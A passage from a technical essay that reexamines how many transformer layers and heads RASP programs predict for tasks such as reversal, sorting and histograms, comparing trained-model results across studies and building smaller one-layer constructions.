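Rescaling turns a token accuracy of 90% on this task into about 74%, which makes the test of the predicted size stricter. The bracket tasks also need a baseline, because favouring valid strings reduces the number of F's but may leave another label in the majority.

Random test inputs can also miss the hard cases. In the histogram task, each letter occurs fewer than four times on average in a string of 100 letters, and 1,000 test strings drawn as in the 2021 experiments will almost certainly include no letter that occurs 15 times in one string. The program can count to any number, but a perfect score on these strings shows only that the model can count to about 12.

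Weiss and colleagues tested on the same range of lengths as they trained on. Longer inputs are a stricter test of whether the predicted size is enough, and a smaller model that passes at the training lengths can fail on them. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues' one-layer models were nearly perfect at length 30, the longest in training, but all of them failed at length 60, whatever their width. Staying within the training lengths is a stricter test of tightness, the claim that no smaller model would work, because smaller models can succeed with methods that work only in that range.

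A failure on longer inputs may be due more to position encoding than to depth. If each position has its own learned vector, training on short inputs never sets the vectors for later positions. Shaw and colleagues showed the effect of position encoding with two versions of their position-by-position parity program. They trained the feed-forward networks to reproduce each program's intermediate values and compiled the remaining weights. The models with absolute positions failed beyond the training lengths, while those with relative positions, which encode only the distance between two tokens, worked at all the lengths tested.

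Huang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their training inputs by random offsets, so that training reached every position vector. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, left out position encodings. Their models are decoders, which can pick up the order of symbols without encodings. They expected that, with encodings, shallow models would fail only on extremely long inputs. Allowing encodings therefore makes success easier and the test of tightness stricter. The 2021 encoders needed position encodings for tasks such as reversal, whose program depends on `indices`.

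The compiled size doesn't include width, which can determine whether a smaller model succeeds. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proves that one layer with one head can count how often the last token occurs in the input if the embedding width is at least the number of distinct tokens. If the alphabet is at least twice as large as the width, the same construction makes errors that grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ on some inputs of length $n$. The 2021 models all had a width of 256 and at most 100 symbols plus BOS, so they were more than wide enough for this method.

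Width can also change how a model counts. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found that small transformers use one of two strategies for the histogram task, depending partly on the sizes of the embedding, the alphabet and the feed-forward network. A narrow model tests the predicted size more strictly, while a wide one is usually the stricter test of tightness. But wider models aren't always easier to train. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, a smaller share of runs succeeded as width increased over part of the range, though the successful runs kept improving. A test of tightness should therefore try several widths at each smaller size.

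### Controls for a stronger test

The 2021 study trained no models larger than the predicted size. If a model with an additional layer or with more heads also fails, the failure at $(L, H)$ probably comes from the training setup. Later studies cover a wider range of sizes, and most of them also test differently:

| Study | Sizes | Runs | Input lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | predicted size and up to three smaller ones | 4 per size | 0–100 in training and testing |
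| Zhao and colleagues | up to 12 layers for addition, with width varied separately | 200–250 per size | addition: up to 35 in training, 40 in testing |
| Yang and colleagues | 1–10 layers, width 256 or 512 | width and learning rate tuned | 201–250 in training, up to 400 in testing |
| Huang and colleagues | layers and heads from 1, 2 and 4; widths including 16, 64 and 256 | best model kept | below 50 in training, up to 150 in testing |
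| Lee and colleagues | 1–4 layers, 2–16 heads | 5 for each of 48 configurations | histogram: 1–7 values in training and testing |

Yang and colleagues also count an output as correct only if every position is right. They tuned width at each depth, so a shallow model could use the larger width without extra layers. The 2021 protocol lacks a comparable control, a model of size $(L-1, H)$ with the doubled width. Comparing it with $(L-1, 2H)$ would show whether the extra heads matter.

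Compiling a program into weights provides a check that doesn't depend on training. The 2021 study left out this step, which Lindner and colleagues later automated. If the compiled network does the task, then weights that do the task exist at that network's width and depth. The training test may use a different width and depth, so the check doesn't show whether a two-layer model of width 256 would work.

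Extra supervision can help explain why a model fails at the predicted size. If the model succeeds when it is also trained to match the program's intermediate values, as in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, but fails when trained only on inputs and outputs, then weights that solve the task exist at that size and ordinary training didn't find them. Weiss and colleagues did something similar for three tasks by supervising attention patterns.

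It also helps to include tasks that the models should fail. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) includes several that C-RASP cannot express, such as parity. Transformers had low accuracy on these tasks even at training lengths, but they were nearly perfect on sorting and majority at up to three times the training length. Passing the tasks that C-RASP cannot express would have suggested that the test was too easy or that the theory did not apply to the models.

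When a task has few possible inputs, we can test a model on all of them instead of a random sample. Lee and colleagues ran their retrained histogram models on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values from six symbols. This settles whether a model is correct on that set, but the number of inputs grows too fast with length for the method to work at the lengths used in 2021. An alphabet of 26 letters already gives more than 300 million strings of length 6.

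Even with these controls, no number of failed runs can prove that a smaller model is incapable of the task. Yang and colleagues chose a family of tasks for which they could prove how many layers a defined class of transformers needs, then trained models on both sides of that limit.

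## What happened at the predicted size and below it

At the predicted size, the best of four runs got more than 99.5% of output tokens right on every task except the most-frequent task. Weiss and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Compiled size $(L, H)$ | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | (2, 1) | 99.99% |
| Histogram with BOS | (1, 1) | 100% |
| Histogram without BOS | (1, 2) | 99.97% |
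| Double histogram | (2, 2) | 99.58% |
| Sort | (2, 1) | 99.96% |
| Most frequent | (3, 2) | 95.99% |
| Dyck-1 prefix labelling | (2, 1) | 99.67% |
| Dyck-2 prefix labelling | (3, 1) | 99.85% |

This is good evidence that the predicted sizes are enough for strings of up to 100 symbols. But a small share of wrong tokens can affect many outputs. In the double histogram, 0.42% of tokens were wrong. The test strings average about 50 letters, so that is roughly one error for every five strings.

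In the most-frequent task, the best model made about two errors per string. Most of each output is padding, with only about 19 letters on average. If the errors were all in the letters, the model got about one letter in ten wrong. Weiss and colleagues trained another model with the same three layers and two heads per layer, but for 250 passes through the data instead of 100, and with an added loss that pushed its attention towards the program's selectors. It reached 99.9% accuracy, so suitable weights exist for this number of layers and heads.

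### Accuracy at smaller sizes

The next table gives Weiss and colleagues' average accuracies in percent, with the tasks whose accuracy fell the most at the top. A dash marks a size they did not test.

| Task | $(L, H)$ | $(L, H-1)$ | $(L-1, H)$ | $(L-1, 2H)$ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse (2, 1) | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 | collapse |
| Double histogram (2, 2) | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 | collapse |
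| Most frequent (3, 2) | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 | modest decline |
| Histogram without BOS (1, 2) | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – | modest decline |
| Dyck-2 (3, 1) | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 | modest decline |
| Dyck-1 (2, 1) | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 | modest decline |
| Sort (2, 1) | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 | no decline |

Weiss and colleagues write that most tasks show "a clear drop in accuracy" and that several of the smaller models fail completely. They say sorting is the main exception because one layer can count the letters and sort them from the counts. Their description fits reversal and the double histogram well, but the other four tasks need a closer look.

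### Why one layer fails at reversal

The two-layer program finds the length $n$ first because the output at position $i$ is the letter at position $n-1-i$. In a one-layer model, the head computes its attention scores before any position has the length. Its score for a pair of positions depends only on those two positions and their letters.

The strings `abcd` and `abcde` show why this is a problem. Output position 1 needs the c at position 2 in `abcd`, but the d at position 3 in `abcde`:

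- In `abcd`, position 1 must give position 2 a higher score than position 3.
- In `abcde`, position 1 must give position 3 a higher score than position 2.

Positions 1, 2 and 3 hold b, c and d in both strings, so the scores are the same and no head can give the most weight to the right letter in both cases. The same conflict arises at every output position except position 0, which needs the last letter. A head can find that letter without knowing the length, by giving later positions higher scores.

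The reversal program still needs two layers with one head each when the input finishes with an end marker, because a position has to fetch the marker's location before it can use it. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) adapted the program to such inputs in *Learning Transformer Programs*. In the first layer, every position copies the marker's index. The feed-forward network then subtracts the position's own index, and the second layer reads from the resulting position.

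The one-layer models still got 23.1% of tokens right on average, compared with about 1% for blind guessing, possibly because a head that gives more weight to later positions returns a blend of the last few letters, and the feed-forward network can recover some of them. A model that got only the first 12 letters of every output right would also score about 23%. With two heads and twice the width, the average rose to 41.2%, equivalent to about the first 23 letters. The averages don't show which positions the models got right.

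The conflict between `abcd` and `abcde` only rules out a one-layer model that fetches each letter directly. A one-layer model could in principle blend the whole string into one vector and decode it, so the argument explains the failure but doesn't prove that two layers are necessary.

### Layers and heads in the double histogram

The double histogram is the only two-layer task in which Weiss and colleagues could remove either a layer or a head. We can separate the two effects by comparing models with the same total number of heads:

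| Total heads | Two layers | One layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5% (one head per layer) | 40.5% (two heads) | 33.0 points |
| 4 | 99.0% (two heads per layer) | 83.5% (four heads, doubled width) | 15.5 points |

The two-layer model did better in both rows. The four-head comparison is more convincing, because the one-layer model did worse despite having more weights. The difference was larger with two heads, but there the one-layer model had fewer weights, which may account for part of it. In both rows, removing a layer also removed a feed-forward network, so the missing attention step may not explain the whole drop in performance.

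With two layers, using one head per layer instead of two also reduced accuracy, by 25.5 points. This fits the program, whose first layer uses two different selectors. A model with one head per layer can't follow those steps as written.

Doubling the one-layer model's heads from two to four and also doubling its width raised accuracy by 43 points, above that of the two-layer model with one head per layer. Doubling both can therefore make up for much of a missing layer. "Clear drop" is a fair description of all three smaller sizes, but the results don't show a simple threshold at two layers.

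### The smaller declines

The histogram without BOS lost only 8 points of accuracy, but "clear drop" is a fair description because its error rate rose from about one token in a thousand to one in twelve. The loss of the correction made by the program's second head could explain a drop of roughly this size. Without that correction, the counts for letters that match the first letter of the string are one too low. This affects the first position of every string and, with 26 letters, about one in 26 of the other positions. At the 2021 input lengths, that is 5.8% of all tokens, so a one-head model that skipped the correction would score about 94%. The trained models averaged slightly less, at 91.9%.

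For the most-frequent task, the verdict depends on what we remove. Taking away one head per layer reduced the average by 1.8 points, from 93.9% to 92.1%. At the predicted size, the best run was already 2.1 points above the average, so a difference of 1.8 points could easily come from variation between runs. Taking away a layer had a larger effect. Correcting for the 62% that a model could get by writing only padding gives:

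| Size | Token accuracy | Corrected for padding |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 93.9% | 84% |
| (3, 1) | 92.1% | 79% |
| (2, 2) | 84.0% | 58% |
| (2, 4), doubled width | 90.2% | 74% |

The loss of a layer was therefore a clear drop, but extra heads and width made up for more than half of it.

The bracket tasks are harder to judge because a model may be able to label many prefixes correctly without tracking the full bracket structure. When a layer was removed, Dyck-2 lost 0.9 points and sorting lost 0.8, too similar to call one a clear drop and the other no effect. The tasks diverged only in the models with doubled heads and width, where sorting recovered to 99.9% and Dyck-2 fell to 94.1%.

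That fall, from 98.8% to 94.1%, must come from training rather than a lack of capacity, because the wider model can do everything the narrower one can by keeping two copies of the narrower model's vector and ignoring the extra head. A single bad run would be enough to explain it, since three runs at 98.8% and one at 80% also average 94.1%. The smaller fall on Dyck-1, from 96.9% to 96.4%, must also come from training. "Clear drop" overstates the Dyck-1 losses of 2.4 and 2.9 points, and the largest Dyck-2 loss is better evidence about training than about how many layers the task needs.

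### What four runs can show

Each test set had about 50,000 tokens, enough to measure a model well, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of runs.

We can sometimes use the average to rule out a successful run. The four one-layer, one-head reversal models averaged 23.1%, so their accuracies add up to about 92%. None of them can have scored higher than that, which means that all four failed. This is the only average in the table that excludes a run with at least 99% accuracy:

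| Task and size | Average | Most runs that could have reached 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse (1, 1) | 23.1% | 0 |
| Reverse (1, 2), doubled width | 41.2% | 1 |
| Double histogram (1, 2) | 40.5% | 1 |
| Double histogram (2, 1) | 73.5% | 2 |
| Double histogram (1, 4), doubled width | 83.5% | 3 |
| Histogram without BOS (1, 1) | 91.9% | 3 |

For example, one perfect run and three runs at 21.6% would average 41.2%, the figure reported for reversal with two heads. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is plausible, because the one-head models scored close to 21.6%. Reporting the best run at every size would have settled this. Anyone can still check by running the published tech-srl script for reversal with one layer.

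Even reporting each run's accuracy can miss large differences between runs. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained 100 two-layer models with one head per layer to sort 16 different numbers, starting each from different random weights. All 100 sorted almost perfectly at the training length. When they switched off the second layer's attention, accuracy stayed the same in 74 models and fell to almost zero in the other 26. Only those 26, which relied on both layers, had kept working on longer inputs when intact.

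About 30% of the time, a set of only four runs would have included no models that use both layers. The result also depends on the training setup. When Gatmiry and colleagues increased the spread of the second layer's initial weights from 0.010 to 0.013, all 100 models used both layers. When they instead increased the first layer's spread to 0.012, none did.

### Later tests with ordinary transformers

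Several later studies trained standard transformers on the same or similar tasks, but none repeated the full 2021 comparison. Friedman and colleagues came closest in their choice of tasks, training standard transformers on all seven as a baseline for a more restricted kind of model. They used the 2021 width of 256 and one of the 2021 learning rates. Their strings had at most 8 or 16 symbols, and they trained on 16,000 examples instead of 50,000. Accuracy generally fell as strings got longer and alphabets got larger.

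The search covered two or three layers with four or eight heads per layer and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. Every model had at least two layers and more heads per layer than the programs predict, so the results can't confirm the failures at one layer or with fewer heads.

A more direct test of reversal seems to contradict the 2021 result. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* reports that models with one layer and one head perfectly or almost perfectly reversed strings written in a two-letter alphabet. The models had a width of 128 and trained on 28,000 strings, either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters long. An output counted as correct only if the whole string was right, so the small alphabet doesn't explain the success.

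The type of model probably explains the difference. These were sequence-to-sequence transformers, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output, so "one layer" means one layer in each. The encoder can gather information about the length, and the decoder can then use it to choose where to read. This allows two attention steps in a row, which a one-layer encoder can't do. The study notes the conflict with the two-layer count and concludes that a smaller model can learn reversal within a known range of lengths.

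The same models failed at reversal outside that range. The study compared reversal with copying a string and with swapping its two letters:

| Task | Shorter than in training | Longer than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and swapping letters | often few or no errors | stopped too early, but the part written was mostly right |
| Reversal | failed | failed, and the beginning of the output was also wrong |

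These results are for models trained on a single task. With more training, models often began to copy strings shorter than those in training, even after accuracy at the training lengths had stopped improving. Models trained on reversal learned to reverse strings of the training lengths but never shorter ones, so they had not learned a method that works at any length.

Huang and colleagues, however, trained decoders to copy strings backwards and found one that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. A decoder writes its answer one symbol at a time, so it can find the letter it has just written in the input and output the one before it. This method doesn't depend on the string's length, but it requires some way to tell repeated letters apart. We can therefore infer little from a decoder's success about whether an encoder, which has to produce the whole reversed string at once,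 needs two layers.

For sorting, Gatmiry and colleagues support the 2021 finding that one layer is enough at the training length. Their one-head models that used only the first layer failed on longer inputs, but models with one layer and two heads worked on them, so longer inputs didn't require a second layer either. Their setup differed from the 2021 one in that their models were decoders without position encodings and no number appeared twice.

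The one-head models that used only the first layer also had a weakness that random tests at the training length would miss. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models on lists of 32 numbers and tested them on shuffled lists of consecutive numbers. The models that used only the first layer got 89% of tokens right, while those that used both layers got all of them right. A fully consecutive list almost never occurs in a random sample, but numbers close together become more common as lists get longer.

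## Shorter programs for the same tasks: sorting, counting and reversal in one layer

In 2021, one-layer models sorted about as well as two-layer ones, probably because a shorter program exists for the strings they were trained on. The two-layer program by Weiss and colleagues works for any alphabet, but their training strings used only 100 symbols. With a fixed alphabet, a program can sort a string using only how often each symbol occurs.

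### Sorting from symbol counts

Weiss and colleagues plotted the attention of their one-layer sorting models and found that each position attended about equally to all parts of the input. They inferred that the models had learned a kind of bucket sort, which counts the copies of each symbol and then writes them out in order.

On `§baab`, a head that reads every position finds the share of the input that each symbol takes up. Since § occurs exactly once, its share is $1/n$, and dividing the other shares by it turns them into counts:

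| | § | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of the input | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| count | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| running total | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| output positions | 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

Each position outputs the first symbol whose running total exceeds the position's index, which gives `§aabb`. For an alphabet of two letters, the RASP program is:

```
all   = select(1, 1, ==)
n     = 1 / aggregate(all, 1 if tokens == "§" else 0)
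num_a = n * aggregate(all, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
sort  = "§" if indices == 0 else ("a" if indices <= num_a else "b")
```

Each additional letter adds another `aggregate`. All of them use the selector `all` and read only the inputs, so they share one head in the first layer. This program's compiled size is (1, 1), compared with (2, 1) for the general program, but it has to name every letter of the alphabet.

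The attention patterns are good evidence for bucket sort, because a head with exactly uniform attention can do little except count. The value it averages at each position is a linear function of the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Normalisation aside, the average therefore depends on how many times each symbol appears and on the length of the input, but not on the order of the symbols. But attention in the trained models was only roughly uniform, so the average could have depended partly on order.

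We can check that a real one-layer transformer has room for the whole algorithm by choosing its weights by hand. Let position $i$ give every letter an attention weight of 1 and give § a weight of $i - \frac{1}{2}$, before softmax divides all the weights by their sum $Z$. Number the letters 0, 1, 2 and so on in alphabetical order, and let $T_k$ be the number of input tokens that are letter $k$ or an earlier letter. The network then scores each letter $c$ as a possible output:

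$$s_c = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(c\,\big(i-\tfrac{1}{2}\big) - \sum_{k<c} T_k\Big)$$

The head's output contains $(i-\frac{1}{2})/Z$ and each letter's count divided by $Z$, so a linear map can compute all the scores. The score changes by $(i - \frac{1}{2} - T_c)/Z$ from letter $c$ to the next. This change is positive only if position $i$ comes after all copies of $c$ and the letters before it, so the correct letter gets the highest score. In `§baab`, $T_a$ is 2, so the change from a to b is negative at position 2 ($1.5 - 2$), which gives the output a, and positive at position 3 ($2.5 - 2$), which gives b.

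These weights need about two vector entries per symbol, which fits within the 2021 width of 256, and they do not use the feed-forward network. One layer with one head is therefore enough to sort strings of up to 100 symbols from an alphabet of 100. The prediction of (2, 1) was a correct upper bound, but not tight.

Weiss and colleagues argue that transformers lose power if each attention head may compare only about $n$ pairs of positions instead of all $n^2$, because sorting takes at least on the order of $n \log n$ operations. That limit applies to sorting by comparison with an unbounded alphabet. With a fixed alphabet of 100 known symbols, a program can sort by counting the copies of each symbol, in time proportional to $n$.

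### Sorting one number at a time

Decoders can also sort with one layer and one head, but by a different method. Huang and colleagues trained decoders on lists of distinct numbers. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, the model must write 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker, one token at a time. The program they extracted from a model with one layer and one head repeatedly selects the smallest number larger than the one it has just written.

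The attention scores are highest for numbers slightly above the current one and fall off for larger ones, so the head returns a blend dominated by the next number. The feed-forward network then reduces the blend to that number. At the separator, the head attends most to the smallest number in the list, which starts the output. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out, and the feed-forward network turns the diffuse blend into the end marker.

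Huang and colleagues counted an output as correct only if every token was right:

| List length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| up to 50 (the training range) | 97.8% |
| 51–100 | 100.0% |
| 101–150 | 100.0% |

They also trained ten models of this size with different random seeds. All ten scored above 90% on the longest lists and could be turned into programs, though there were only two distinct programs among the ten.

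The model did worst at its training lengths, which is unusual. The range of numbers may explain this, since all lists used numbers from a set of 150. The head separates candidates best when they are just above the current number. The gaps between neighbouring values are wide in short lists and shrink as lists get longer, until a list of 150 distinct numbers contains the whole set. Longer lists were therefore easier in this respect, although the model had to spread its attention over more positions.

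Gatmiry and colleagues' one-layer, one-head decoders failed on longer lists, so a model of this size does not always learn a method that works at any length. Huang and colleagues trained on many different lengths, which may have helped.

The extracted program would not solve the 2021 sorting task. With repeated letters, as in `baab`, it would skip the second a. It also depends on the previous output, which an encoder does not have. It is not a one-step program in the original RASP either, because picking the smallest number larger than the previous output requires numerical scores, like those `select_best` uses.

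### Counting with a single average

The head that counts symbols for sorting can also solve both histogram tasks that seemed to need more heads or layers. The programs still need $1/n$, because writing an input twice in a row doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged, as *When Can Transformers Count to n?* points out. Without BOS, the programs get $1/n$ from position 0, as the program for `length` does.

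On `aba`, $1/n$ is 1/3, and the shares are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. Each position divides its own letter's share by $1/n$, which gives 2, 1, 2. The 2021 program needed a second head to check whether position 0 held the same letter, but a program that has every letter's share doesn't need that head.

In the double histogram, each position uses the same shares to count the letters that occur as often as its own. The most-frequent task also breaks ties by the order in which letters first appear. For each letter, the program can average a sequence with $2^{-i}$ at every position $i$ that holds the letter and 0 elsewhere. The letter that appears first gets the larger result, because the later powers of two add up to less than the first one. In `§abbccddd`, b and c both occur twice. Before division by $n$, b gets $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$ and c gets $1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32$, so b comes first.

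| Task | 2021 program, any alphabet | Program for a fixed alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Histogram without BOS | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Double histogram | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Most frequent | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |

The lower accuracy of the smaller 2021 models therefore cannot prove that the tasks needed the missing heads or layers. For the histogram without BOS, where one-head models averaged 91.9%, we can go further and show that suitable weights exist at the size that failed. The feed-forward network uses one hidden unit for each letter $c$:

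$$\max(0,\ f_c + o_c - 1)$$

Here $f_c$ is letter $c$'s share of the input, and $o_c$ is 1 if the position holds $c$ and 0 if not. Only the unit for the position's own letter can be positive, and its value is that letter's share, $f$. The network then gives every possible count $k$ the score $kf - k^2/(2n)$. If the letter occurs $m$ times, $f$ is $m/n$, and the score is highest at $k = m$. For the letter `a` in `aba`, the counts 1, 2 and 3 score 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, so the output is 2.

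With 26 letters, this takes 26 of the 2021 models' 512 hidden units, so the lower accuracy must have come from training. Behrens and colleagues devised the construction for the hidden units for inputs of a fixed length, and the scores extend it to inputs of varying length.

The double histogram requires more computation from the feed-forward network. Each position has to pick out its own letter's count and then compare it with the other 25 counts, but a standard transformer's feed-forward network has only one hidden layer, so it cannot easily do these two steps in sequence. It could use separate hidden units for each ordered pair of letters, but there are 650 such pairs and the 2021 models had 512 units. Although a more efficient arrangement might need fewer units, this limit may be why one-layer models did so much worse on the double histogram than on sorting, even though both tasks have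 (1, 1) programs.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* describes a similar trade-off for a related task, finding how often the most frequent token occurs. Its one-layer construction uses a feed-forward network whose width grows with the square of the alphabet size. With a second layer, attention can pick out the largest count, so the wide network is unnecessary. A second layer can make a task easier to implement or learn even if one layer could gather all the necessary information.

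### How trained one-layer models count

Behrens and colleagues studied the histogram task in one-layer models with one head. Their main experiments used strings of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. The models had no position vectors, and they did not need to find $n$ because the length was fixed. The study varied the embedding width and the number of hidden units in the feed-forward network from 1 to 128, with five runs for each combination.

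The paper describes two strategies:

- **Relation-based counting** compares tokens in the attention head, as the 2021 program does. The result of the comparison already reflects the count, so the feed-forward network has little left to do.
- **Inventory-based counting** collects the shares of all symbols, and the feed-forward network looks up the one that belongs to the position's own token. This is the method of the fixed-alphabet programs.

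For an alphabet of $T$ symbols, Behrens and colleagues construct exact solutions with an embedding width of $T$ and these numbers of hidden units:

| How the model combines tokens | Strategy | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| softmax attention, with BOS | relation-based | 1 |
| softmax attention, without BOS | inventory-based | $T$ |
| attention without softmax, with or without BOS | relation-based | 1 |
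| fixed weights that ignore the tokens | inventory-based | $T$ |

In the construction with softmax and BOS, a position gives equal weight to BOS and to every copy of its own token, and less to other tokens, so BOS receives less weight when there are more copies. For strings of 10 tokens, the weight on BOS is about 0.19 if the token occurs once, 0.15 if three times and 0.13 if five times. A single hidden unit can pass this weight on, and the output layer can convert it into a count.

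Without BOS, this method fails because softmax weights always add up to one. If every token carries the same marker, the average marker is the same for every input. The feed-forward network therefore has to distinguish the symbols, which takes about one hidden unit per symbol. Attention without softmax avoids this limit because its weights can add up to a total that depends on the count.

The trained models largely followed this division. One softmax model with BOS reached 99.9% accuracy with only two hidden units. Without BOS, a softmax model reached 99.47% with 32 hidden units, one for each symbol, while models with very few hidden units did poorly. Behrens and colleagues examined some of the successful models and found the expected patterns, although the weights did not match the constructions exactly. It is less clear which strategy a model uses when it is large enough to implement both.

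In these experiments, models without a BOS token needed more hidden units but no additional head. Behrens and colleagues conclude that a single head can do this task without BOS, and they take RASP to predict otherwise. But it is the 2021 program, which counts by comparing tokens, that needs a second head without BOS. RASP can also express inventory-based counting, and that program needs only one head.

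These results also help explain why the one-head histogram models failed in 2021. Those models had more than enough width and hidden units for inventory-based counting, but their strings varied in length, up to 100 letters. When Behrens and colleagues increased the length to 30 without training for longer, accuracy fell even at sizes for which a solution exists. They also trained two-layer models, which behaved much like the one-layer models except near the sizes where models begin to succeed.

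If the embedding width is smaller than the alphabet, the token vectors overlap and the counts of different symbols interfere with each other. Softmax can reduce this interference by exaggerating the difference between a matching token and a similar one. Behrens and colleagues use softmax to construct solutions of width $\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil + 2$, far below $T$ for large alphabets. For models with BOS, they also construct a solution of width 4, but it requires very precise arithmetic, and none of their trained models learned it.

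*When Can Transformers Count to n?* proves a further limit on relation-based counting, where the feed-forward network has to invert a weight of 1/count. A standard feed-forward network that outputs the count as a number needs a width proportional to $n$ to do this accurately enough to tell all counts up to $n$ apart. The models of Behrens and colleagues instead output a score for each possible count, which is why one hidden unit can be enough. Whether the network must be wide therefore depends on the form of the output, which the RASP program does not specify.

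*When Can Transformers Count to n?* trained models with embedding widths of 16, 32 and 64 to count every symbol in strings of 50 to 200 tokens. Errors grew with the alphabet, and the wider models could handle larger alphabets. At width 64, adding layers and heads reduced the errors, but every model still made more errors as the alphabet grew. Extra layers and heads can therefore partly compensate for a narrow model.

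### Packing the whole input into one number

Reversal depends on the order of the symbols, so counts are not enough. But a single average can also store the order. The program gives each symbol a whole-number code smaller than some base $B$, multiplies the code at position $j$ by $B^j$, and averages over the whole input. Multiplying the average by $n$ gives a number whose digits in base $B$ are the codes of the input symbols:

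```
all     = select(1, 1, ==)
n       = 1 / aggregate(all, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
packed  = n * aggregate(all, code(tokens) * B^indices)
reverse = symbol(digit(packed, n - indices - 1))
```

The function `digit` reads one digit of the number, counting from zero at the right, and `symbol` turns the code back into a letter. Both are elementwise operations.

For "hey", let the codes be 1 for e, 2 for h and 3 for y, and let $B$ be 10. The three products are $2 \times 1$, $1 \times 10$ and $3 \times 100$. They add up to 312, so the average is 104. The other `aggregate` gives 1/3, so $n$ is 3, and multiplying 104 by 3 recovers 312. Each position can now read the digit it needs:

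| Position | Digit to read | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hundreds | 3 | y |
| 1 | tens | 1 | e |
| 2 | units | 2 | h |

Both `aggregate` steps use the selector `all`, so the compiled size is (1, 1).

The same argument applies to tasks other than reversal. The packed number gives every position the entire input, and RASP does not restrict elementwise operations, so one of them can compute any output that the input and the position determine. All eight of the 2021 tasks therefore have a (1, 1) program, and so does parity. With exact arithmetic, no such task needs more than one layer and one head in RASP, so a larger compiled size is a property of the program, not the task. To show that a task needs more layers, we have to limit something, such as the precision of the numbers or the functions that the feed-forward network can compute.

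The packed number is impractical because it needs too much precision. Storing one symbol from an alphabet of 100 takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, so a string of 100 symbols takes about 664 bits. A single-precision number has 24 significant bits, enough for three such symbols, and a double-precision number has 53, enough for seven.

If the inputs have a maximum length, we can avoid the problem by spreading the string over many numbers. For each position $j$, the program averages a sequence that has the symbol's code at position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. Strings of up to 100 symbols take 100 averages, each storing one symbol and needing only modest precision. All the averages use the selector `all`, so RASP still counts one layer and one head.

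A real one-layer transformer cannot implement this version directly. The values to be averaged depend on the token and the position together, but the input vector is only the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and the linear map that computes the values cannot combine the two in the required way. A feed-forward network could, but it would add a layer, as in Tracr's version of sorting, bringing the total to two, the same as the ordinary reversal program.

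Softmax can pack symbols within one layer because its weights grow exponentially with the scores. If the score increases by $\ln B$ from each position to the next, the weight is multiplied by $B$ each time, which gives the powers of $B$ without any preparation. The one-layer reversal models of 2021 may have learned a rough version of this. Even with enough precision, the feed-forward network would still have to separate the digits, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

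*When Can Transformers Count to n?* proves that one-layer models face a capacity limit in finding how often the most frequent token occurs, however large the feed-forward network is. Suppose the first part of the input lists one set of symbols and the second part lists another, without repeats within either part. The answer is 2 if the sets share a symbol and 1 if they do not. The position that gives the answer is in the second part, so all its information about the first part has to pass through its attention heads.

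A classic result about communication says that deciding whether two sets overlap can require a number of bits proportional to the size of the sets. For a model with embedding width $d$, $h$ heads and $p$ bits per number, an alphabet of $m$ symbols and inputs of length $n$, it follows that

$$d \cdot h \cdot p \ \ge\ \Omega(\min\{m, n\})$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". Packing many symbols into one number does not escape this limit, because it saves width only by using more precision. At the 2021 sizes the limit is not a serious obstacle. With a width of 256, one head and 24 bits per number, the left side is 6,144, while the alphabet for the most-frequent task has 26 letters. The argument also breaks down with a second layer, because every position can then gather information in the first layer and pass it on in the second.

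## Proving that fewer layers cannot work, and testing the proof in training

In unrestricted RASP, one layer and one head are enough for all eight of the 2021 tasks, because a single average can encode the whole input. Proving that a task needs more layers therefore requires a weaker language, in which some tasks have no shallow program. The language must also match a class of transformers exactly, because otherwise a transformer might do something that no program in the language can. C-RASP, the variant of RASP built on counting, meets both conditions. Yang and colleagues used it to prove that for every depth there is a task that needs one more layer.

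### Formulas that count

We can write a C-RASP program as a formula that is true or false at each position of a string. It has these parts:

- $Q_a$ is true at the positions that hold the symbol a.
- $\#[\phi]$ is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where the formula $\phi$ is true.
- Counts can be added, multiplied by fixed whole numbers and compared, as in $2\,\#[Q_a] \le 3\,\#[Q_b]$.
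- "And", "or" and "not" combine formulas into larger ones.

A formula accepts a string if it is true at the last position.

Each count corresponds to a RASP `aggregate` over the current position and all earlier ones. But C-RASP has no `indices`, its selectors cannot compare one position with another, and its elementwise operations are limited to logic and simple arithmetic. A program therefore cannot weight positions by powers of a base or read digits out of a number, so it cannot pack the input into one average.

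The depth of a formula is the largest number of counts nested inside one another. For example, this formula accepts strings that consist of a block of a's followed by a block of b's:

$$Q_b \ \wedge\ \#[Q_a] \ge 1 \ \wedge\ \#\big[Q_a \wedge \#[Q_b] \ge 1\big] = 0$$

The string must end in b, contain an a, and have no a that comes after a b. The last condition puts a count of b's inside a count of a's, so the formula has depth 2:

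| | `aabb` | `abab` |
|---|---|---|
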